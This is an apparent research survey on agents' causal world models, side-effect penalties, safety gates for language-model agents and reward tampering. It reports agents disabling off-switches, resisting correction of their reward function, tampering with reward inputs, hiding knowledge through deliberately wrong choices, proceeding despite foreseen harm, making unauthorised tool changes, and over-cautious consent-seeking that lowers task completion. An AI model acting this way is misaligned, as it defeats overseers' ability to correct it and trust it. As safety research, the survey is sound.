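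But this algorithm assumes a perfect agent, and someone has to supply the direct effects of the agent's decision and their probabilities. For the sprinkler, they would have to supply how likely the grass is to be wet with the sprinkler on or off, in rain or dry weather. The algorithm can then recover the link between the month and rain. In other environments, it can also recover the later consequences of the agent's direct effects. An overseer who wants to know what an agent believes its own actions do would therefore have to supply part of the answer.

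### What long tasks reveal about an agent's actions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover those direct effects by changing the agent's goal instead of its environment. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove that the transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each next state after each action in each state, can be worked out from the behaviour of an agent that can reach many goals with several steps. These are interventional predictions because the agent sees the whole state and sets the action itself.

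Suppose a robot's attempts to grip a cup succeed with probability p = 0.7. An overseer gives it a choice of two goals:

- wave, then make ten attempts and succeed at most k times
- nod, then make ten attempts and succeed more than k times

The robot must make the same attempts either way, so it can only choose the likelier goal, and its first movement shows which one it chose. The chance of at most k successes is 35% when k = 6, so the robot nods, and 62% when k = 7, so it waves. The overseer subtracts 0.5 from the value of k at which the robot switched and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

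For an imperfect agent, let δ now be its failure rate, defined so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If it can do this for goals with up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each attempt counts as two steps, returning to the cup and getting the required result, so 100 attempts and the first movement make 201 steps. For p = 0.7, the limit is 0.046 for a perfect agent. It is 0.145 for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate, but falls to 0.014 if that agent keeps up the same rate on goals with 20,001 steps. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on very long tasks.

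The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. An agent that wants the cup in its gripper after one movement needs to know which movement is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

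| Steps of experience | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The procedure still worked because failures were rare enough on average. Beyond a depth of 50, longer questions hardly helped, so most of the remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned.

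However, each agent had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. It is not evidence that an agent built without one, such as a network that maps images directly to movements, would learn one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for agents with a failure rate below 1/2. Above that rate, the method can reveal nothing, because an agent could flip a coin between waving and nodding and still have at least half the best possible chance of success.

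Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot can choose between a run of successes and a run of failures:

0.7³ = 0.343 > 0.3 > 0.7⁴ = 0.240

The agent would bet on three successes in a row over a single failure, but not on four in a row. Those two choices show that p, the probability of success, is between 0.682 and 0.724. If the agent is reliable enough, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than in Richens and colleagues' general bound.

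The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look identical to it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive, but explains that the goals refer to the real states and the agent has unlimited time, so after its first action it can wander at random until it happens to make the required attempts. The agent may achieve the goal without knowing it, and needs to know only which of the two bets is better.

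We therefore learn little from this result about how agents cope with hidden causes, such as the severity of a patient's illness. It assumes that the agent bets well on events it can't see, but doesn't show how it could have learned to. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were judged on speed.

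### Does the agent use the model it contains?

A doctor could follow a printed list that gives the right drug for every value of q. The list switches drugs at q = 5/7, so a reader could work out that p is 0.7, even though the number isn't on the list and the doctor has never thought about it. The theorems show that a policy contains a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

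This distinction matters when someone wants to predict behaviour outside the conditions the theorem covers. Within those conditions, an agent with the list treats patients as well as one that calculates. An agent that calculates from p could also use p for a new task, while the list covers only the choices on it. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any score that depends on the modelled variables, but an agent with the list would need some way to extract the model from its own policy and plan with it.

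Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for boards that never occurred in training. This is evidence that the network uses its model of the board, although that model represents the state of a game and not the effects of the network's actions.

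### Why trained systems still fail

The theorems are consistent with the failures described in earlier sections, because the systems that failed did not meet the theorems' conditions. The CoinRun agent had high regret once researchers moved the coin, and the image networks that relied on colour failed on many edited images. Each theorem's condition covers every intervention or goal in a large set, so a high score in familiar settings doesn't show that an agent meets it.

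The 2024 theorem also implies that no method can produce an agent that copes with all the interventions from training data that leave the causal structure undetermined. Such an agent's choices would reveal the structure, which can't be recovered from the data. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. A designer who wants robustness therefore still needs interventions or extra assumptions, even when training a network only to act well.

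It is also hard to confirm that a real system meets the theorem's conditions. To measure regret, overseers need to know the best achievable score after each intervention, and calculating that generally requires a causal model of the environment. Overseers who had such a model would have less need to recover one from the agent. In practice they could test a sample of interventions, but the theorem would not then cover the untested ones.

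Even an agent that meets the conditions may be ignorant of things its overseers care about:

- Effects outside the score. The 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. A delivery robot scored on parcels need not know that its route disturbs nesting birds. If its supervisors' reactions affect its score, on the other hand, it must model those reactions to be robust to changes in them.
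- Rare outcomes. For an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts, the 2025 error limit at 201 steps is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, even for a perfect agent.
- Causes within a single time step. Suppose a motor overheats and a warning light comes on in the same step. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, until someone unscrews the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

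### What an overseer could recover

An overseer often wants to know what an agent believes, including where it is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover these beliefs if we instead assume that the agent has a world model and chooses goals that are nearly the best according to that model, whether or not the model is accurate. If a robot wrongly believed that its grip succeeded 90% of the time, the procedure would recover 0.9 from its switching point. Because this version of the result assumes that the agent has a world model, it no longer proves that one exists.

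The method needs only the agent's choices, so an overseer could use it on a system whose internal workings a company keeps secret. It uses only the agent's first action after each question, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the task. For example, to find out whether an agent expects some action to switch off a camera, the overseer could offer it bets on how often the camera would switch off in 100 attempts, without letting it try the action.

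Recovering the whole model would take many questions. Richens and colleagues' small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If an overseer halves the range of possible switching points with each question, 100 attempts require about seven questions per probability, or 14,000 in total. The work grows faster with the 2024 procedure, which finds each variable's causes by holding all the others at every combination of values. For 20 yes-or-no variables, that means 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10 million probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can skip some of this work if the overseer already knows some of the causes. For a large system, asking about a few dangerous actions is more realistic than recovering the whole model.

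The answers also depend on the agent acting on what it knows. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not always do so in Zhang's experiment, so an overseer who inferred its beliefs from its choices could have got them wrong. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that planning errors can hide knowledge, and that examining the network's internal activations might uncover it. An agent could also choose the wrong bets on purpose to conceal what it knows. The procedure would then return a false model, and an overseer might not be able to tell from the choices alone that it was false.

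## Can an agent avoid side effects if it mispredicts what its actions cause?

A delivery robot whose reward counts only parcels has no reason to avoid disturbing nesting birds, even if its world model includes them. The disturbance is a side effect, a change to the world that the task does not require. Designers can't list every such change in advance, so researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general by measuring how far an agent moves the world from some baseline.

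### How the penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β is the weight on that difference. A robot crossing a room should then walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but a robot making an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

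One simple choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 0 if the agent can't get there and closer to 1 the sooner it can. Averaging the losses over all states x in the set S gives

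d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a level has 100 states and travel time doesn't count. If pushing a box into a corner puts 40 states out of reach and pushing it sideways puts 10 out of reach, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1. The simpler measure gives both pushes a penalty of 1 if neither can be fully undone.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could go on to earn under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

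Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

For example, an agent might be able to earn 10, 10 and 20 under three auxiliary rewards if it does nothing, and 10, 4 and 20 if it breaks a vase. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 40, so with λ = 0.67 breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 6/40 = 0.10. The method relies on the agent's abilities to pursue different goals rising and falling together, so that preserving its ability to pursue random goals also preserves its ability to pursue the one the designers failed to write down. In one small grid world, five random rewards were enough.

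AUP also penalises an agent for gaining abilities. An agent about to be shut down can preserve its abilities by disabling the off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In both groups' experiments, agents penalised only for losses relative to inaction disabled the switch.

### What to compare the world with

Researchers have tried three main baselines, and each can encourage a different kind of bad behaviour.

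| Baseline | Compares the world with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes the agent did not cause, such as taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful work, such as rescuing a vase from the belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back to break |
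| Inaction at each step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Causing delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it later |

The agent puts the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation at every later step, and the agent can avoid further penalties only by letting it break.

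The usual remedy for delayed harm is to forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues' off-switch level shows why the forecast is needed. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now yields 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it yields 249, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty close to 250. Of the seven agents Turner and colleagues tested, only one behaved well on all five levels. It compared each action with doing nothing at that step, looked ahead, and was penalized for gains as well as losses.

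Even a perfect forecast can give a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

### Why "do nothing" needs an interventional forecast

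Both inaction baselines require a forecast of what happens if the agent is made to do nothing, or P(s′ | h, do(∅)), where h is the history and s′ is the resulting state. Krakovna and colleagues took these outcomes from a perfect model of the environment. They also mention an earlier definition by Armstrong and Levinstein, which conditions on the AI never having been turned on. Conditioning gives the same forecast as intervening only if whether the system is on is unrelated to other conditions in the world, as when a coin flip decides it. If staff leave the system off in quiet weeks, conditioning on "off" predicts a quiet week, even though turning the system off in a busy week wouldn't make that week quiet.

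A model fitted to logs can make the same mistake. Suppose a plant's logs cover 1,000 shifts, and the cooling pump was working in 800 of them and failing in 200. Operators could hear when the pump was failing, but the logs don't record sound. The operators throttled the line whenever the pump was failing and otherwise left the controls alone. The table gives the chance that the plant overheats during a shift for each combination of pump condition and operator action, including the two that never occurred.

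| | Controls left alone | Line throttled |
|---|---|---|
| Pump sound (800 shifts) | 1% | 1% (never occurred) |
| Pump failing (200 shifts) | 90% (never occurred) | 40% |

A model fitted to the logs learns

P(overheat | nothing) = 8/800 = 0.01

P(overheat | throttle) = 80/200 = 0.40

The interventional probabilities are

P(overheat | do(nothing)) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188

P(overheat | do(throttle)) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.088

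Now suppose an agent that can't hear the pump is penalized for raising the risk of overheating above the forecast for doing nothing. Throttling lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, but the fitted model predicts that it raises the risk by 39 points. The agent is therefore penalized for the faults that led the operators to throttle.

If the penalty instead compares the actual outcome with the forecast baseline, even an agent that spends its shifts washing windows is penalized, because the plant overheats in 18.8% of those shifts while the model forecasts 1% under "do nothing".

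The error can also hide harm. If firefighters stand back only from buildings that cannot be saved, a model fitted to their records will predict that a building will collapse if the agent does nothing. An agent that knocks down a sound building would then receive almost no penalty. If a next-state predictor ignores the action, the agent receives no penalty whatever it does.

Adding a microphone would remove the plant's confounder, but the logs would still contain no case where operators left a failing pump alone. The designers would need a simulator, engineering knowledge or a dangerous experiment to find out what happens in such a case.

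### Where SafeLife's baseline came from

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test for side effects, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. It noted that penalties such as AUP needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife. The agents earned rewards for building grey cells or removing red ones, while the side-effect score measured damage to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small network that compressed the agent's view into one number.

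| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | AUP's reward compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Neither baseline in this experiment came from someone else's records. The agent learned the value of doing nothing from its own trial and error, so its reasons for doing nothing weren't hidden from it, unlike the plant operators' reasons. To score side effects, the researchers compared the final green cells with those that would have existed had the level run without the agent, which a simulator can calculate.

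A penalty based on the starting state did better than AUP at protecting green cells in two of the tasks where little else changed. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. AUP also needed tuning, because agents stopped moving when the penalty was large enough.

Overman and Bayati have since adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They replace the auxiliary rewards with overseers' scores and use a designated cautious action as the baseline.

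### What tool-using agents change without permission

Tests of language-model agents often compare an agent's changes with what the user authorised, so they don't need to predict what would have happened without the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program replayed each agent's changes and flagged any that the user had not authorised. For example, when the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, four of the models also commented on a linked internal ticket.

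Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. It was 9.4% for isolated items, 22.1% when the item belonged to a series or thread, and 21.0% when related records were in another tool.

Ambiguous requests account for much of the total. A request was ambiguous if, for example, two emails fitted it. In these cases the benchmark counted any change an agent made before asking a clarifying question as a violation, and agents made such a change in 38.8% of runs. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

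Many of these errors probably come from misjudging what the user wanted rather than mispredicting what an action will do. A model that comments on a ticket presumably knows that the comment will appear there. Asking models to list their intended changes first lowered the violation rate from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 18.3% to 13.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. If the models followed this instruction, they sometimes listed an unauthorised change and then made it. Telling them to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named lowered the rates to 7.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 5.2% for GPT-5.4, but task success fell by 13 to 17 points.

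A tool's definition can also include its effects. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each definition specifies whether the tool reads data, changes data or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program can then check whether an agent asked before each irreversible action, without a human or another model having to judge. Training on examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools.

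The habit of asking first carried over only partly to the shop. Models that never saw the effect labels had learned to ask in response to particular tool names, and showing models the labels helped only a little.

### Forecasting consequences before acting

A world model can also filter an agent's actions based on their predicted consequences, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls such a filter a safety gate.

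*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in artificial systems where the true consequences of actions were known. The training data came from randomly chosen interventions, so hidden confounding was not a problem. Scores ran from 0, for as few safety violations as a planner that knows the true system, to 1, for as many as a planner that assumes nothing will change. A planner whose model learned a separate mechanism for each variable scored 0.25 in systems of 10 variables and 0.41 in systems of 20. The best ordinary model scored 0.31 and 0.53, although the gap for 10 variables was within the noise. Causal structure helped more when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training (0.18 against 0.28). Madapathi withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the model behind it had learned an empty causal graph.

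In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents with no forecasts, with forecasts they could request, or with a gate that blocked actions whose forecasts looked unsafe. The safety score for digital work runs from 0 to 100, and the household columns give the percentage of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety.

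| Agent | Digital work, no forecast | Optional forecast | Gate | Household, no forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents in digital work, but only for Gemini in the household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens in digital work. Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. Agents requested them in at most 16% of cases in the household tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that many agents rarely consult a world model. In digital work, agents usually changed their action after a forecast, but the new action was seldom safer.

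Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by changing the text the gate gave the Qwen agent. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised the agent's safety score by another 3.5 points but cut its task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that does little breaks few rules, so a higher safety score isn't enough to show that a gate predicts harm.

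The researchers also replaced the forecasts with the results of running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the model's own forecasts, so errors in forecasting the next step don't seem to have been the main obstacle for this agent.

Forecasts of later steps missed more of the risks, but this result is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues scored the forecasts against what the agent went on to do in a recording. A forecaster therefore had to predict the agent's later choices as well as the effects of its current action. If a gate changes those choices, the recording no longer shows what would happen.

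Gates are also weaker when an agent can keep revising its proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a gate wrongly passes 5% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent. If an agent submits ten harmful versions of a plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

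An agent can also forecast the effects of its actions itself. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models draw a causal influence diagram before acting, which is a causal graph that marks the agent's decisions and the quantities it is scored on. On tests with risky code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% of requests with this method and 30.8% with an ordinary safety prompt. On harmless phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer, mostly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading messages. The software checked the diagrams for structural errors such as cycles, but not for accuracy. Repeating the test with deliberately wrong diagrams would show whether the causal content helped or only the extra caution did.

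### Do agents fail to foresee the harm, or foresee it and proceed?

Wrong predictions cause some failures. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict how its environment responds raised its accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a change to a mail server would not work and chose another fix. The model without this training predicted that the change would work and ran out of time.

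In other cases, agents seem to have the knowledge they need. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests built from the same 328 risky episodes. Models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time from a short description and 60% to 88% of the time from a full record of the episode, but when they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The models are now old, and the researchers had selected episodes in which agents behaved riskily, so the last result overstates how often agents fail in general. The first two tests contained only risky cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly.

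*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each harmful task with a harmless twin. In one task, an agent books a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another has a note that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the twin, the tub is at 32 °C. Flagship and general-purpose open-weight models made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. They completed at least 91.8% of the harmless twins. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate of harmful bookings fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

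According to server logs, the agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, and they flagged the harm when asked about the same pages. Models that reasoned before acting often wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. One DeepSeek model did this in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and the other reasoning models examined did so in 50% to 69% of theirs. Writing down the conflict before booking is better evidence of foresight than answering a later question, because the question itself can prompt a model to look for danger.

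The agents may have proceeded for reasons other than giving safety too little weight. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents used the facts on screen even less often. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of the five configurations they left at least a third of the harmless twins unfinished.

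Agents may also fail to check what they have already caused. In *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool sometimes gave an unclear reply about whether a change had gone through. In 235 of 310 such episodes, agents neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. They completed 67 of 180 tasks when the change had gone through and 14 of 180 when it hadn't. The 15 open-weight models tested varied widely in ability, and three completed no tasks even under normal conditions.

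To separate a failure to foresee harm from a decision to proceed, researchers could save an agent's state just before the harmful action and run several copies from that point. One copy would list what the action will change and for whom, without any mention of safety. Another would simply act. A third would act after reading a correct list of the effects, and a fourth after reading an irrelevant list of the same length, since Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant text can also raise safety scores. If the copy that simply acts causes the harm and the irrelevant list makes no difference, the results would point to different faults:

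| Agent's own forecast | After reading the correct list | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the harm | Stops | It failed to foresee the harm |
| Includes the harm | Stops | It could foresee the harm but did not use that knowledge unprompted |
| Includes the harm | Proceeds | It foresaw the harm and proceeded |

Harmless twins would show whether the correct list makes agents more accurate or only more reluctant to act. A better world model would mainly help with the first fault. A reminder when the agent acts may be enough to fix the second, as it was for most of the models in Zhang's time-travel experiment. To address the third, the overseer would need to block the action or change the agent's goal.

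## Would an agent that understands its influence tamper with its reward?

An agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions may also foresee ways to change its own reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point whenever a doorstep camera registers a parcel. It could earn points by delivering parcels, by editing the program that counts them, or by holding a photograph of a parcel up to the camera. The last two are reward tampering, which means gaining reward by changing the reward process or the information it receives, instead of by doing the task.

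If an agent delivered empty boxes because the program counts those too, its designers would have rewarded the wrong thing, as with the robot arm that learned to spin. The agent would not be tampering with its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that wireheading (an older word for an agent manipulating its own reward signal) needs a different remedy. A better reward function may stop the empty boxes, but it does not help if the agent controls the signal.

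### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive could arise. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The robot's diagram contains three routes from action to reward:

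- action → parcel on the doorstep → camera image → reward
- action → counting program → reward
- action → photograph in front of the lens → camera image → reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) revises an analysis first published in 2019. It looks for instrumental goals, which are events that an agent can cause and that in turn raise its reward. An event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. All three routes are such paths, though the designers want only the one through the parcel.

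A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. The diagram also shows the real causes of reward, which may differ from what the agent believes. If the robot's world model wrongly predicts that editing the program does nothing, the robot has no reason to try it.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues' example of tampering with the reward function is a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it earns

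R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the program starts with these values reversed. A user on the agent's route corrects them if the agent passes. The agent can also flip the sign of either value by stepping on that value's square on the grid. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making both values +1 and collecting all the diamonds and rocks.

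The proposed remedy goes back to Schmidhuber in 2007. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximise

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a later step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

It forecasts the future states and judges them all by the function it has now. Flipping a sign no longer raises the total directly, because today's function also scores tomorrow's rocks. But tomorrow the agent will choose its actions by tomorrow's function, so designers have to decide whether it should take that into account. With one diamond and two rocks, the agents end up as follows:

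| Agent | What happens to its reward function | What it collects | Reward it observes per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | It makes both values +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, considers later changes | It avoids the user and keeps the wrong values | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | The user corrects it in passing | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

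### What each agent has to predict

An agent that considers later changes to its reward function needs to predict how its actions will affect that function and how the function will affect its later actions. It then has a reason to preserve its current function, so that it will keep pursuing the same goals. This is useful when an accident or a vandal might change the function, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid correction. If such an agent accepts corrections only because it doesn't foresee their effect, a better world model could lead it to resist them.

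An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function still has to predict the world correctly, but it plans as if it will use its current function for every later decision. It therefore has no reason to prevent or seek a correction. However, its plans can rest on a false assumption about its own behaviour. For example, a robot might tear out a kitchen at eleven, planning to install a new one, although its owners will switch it to gardening at noon.

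Whether an agent tampers may depend on its learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* summarises a study by Langlois and Everitt of agents whose actions a person may override. The study found that some standard agents ignore that possibility. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may produce agents that ignore overrides, while some versions of SARSA may produce agents that plan around them. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action follows it, whereas SARSA uses the action that actually followed.

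Both designs also need the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own later settings. If the agent considers later changes to the function, the function must also contain no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.

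### Learning the reward without steering it

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that expect corrections and plan for them. In one design, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it can't change. This gives it an incentive to get better evidence, which is usually desirable, but the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The designers have to specify how feedback relates to the goal, including when the agent has corrupted that feedback.

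Another design uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and waiting. This resembles the inaction baseline for side effects and has the same weakness. The agent needs an interventional forecast of the user's choices under the harmless policy. If past agents waited only when users were already satisfied, a model fitted to records of their behavior would predict too few corrections. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

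### When the camera is the weak point

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function can still feed that function false inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can cover part of its camera's view with pictures of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count this as input tampering because it changes how the image relates to the actual diamonds in a way the designers didn't allow for. Turning the camera doesn't count as tampering. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, blocking the view makes navigation harder, which discourages tampering. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that deterrent.

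One remedy, from Hibbard (2012), is to reward what the agent *believes* about the world instead of what the camera shows. This works only if the agent's beliefs take its own interference into account. Suppose there is a diamond in the goal area 10% of the time, and the camera is always right unless the agent covers it with a picture of a diamond. Then

P(diamond | image shows one) = 1

P(diamond | image shows one, do(cover lens)) = 0.1

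If the agent covers the lens with a picture of a diamond, a sound world model would assign only a 10% probability to a real diamond, so the agent would get little reward. A model that treats the picture as ordinary evidence would be certain of a diamond, and the agent would get the full reward. That is close to self-delusion, because the agent put the picture there itself. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets.

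### Does reward track the world or the signal?

These designs leave open how an agent learns what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that has to learn this from observation can never fully separate the message from what the message is about. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen, but they disagree about what would happen if it put a sheet of paper with a "1" between box and camera:

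| | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward if it tracks the box | Reward if it tracks the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day so far | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in between | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

More days without paper can't settle the question, because the data would still lack action support. The CoinRun agent could not move the coin, but this agent can run the experiment itself by putting paper in front of the camera. It would then receive 1 and reject the explanation based on the box. No result could count against the explanation based on the camera, because the reward really does come through the camera.

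Some invented numbers show why it may be worth testing. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%, and the test costs one unit of reward. If reward does track the camera, the agent can gain 0.4 at every later step. Over N steps, the expected net gain is

0.01 × 0.4 × N − 1

This is positive if N is more than 250. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards would not bother.

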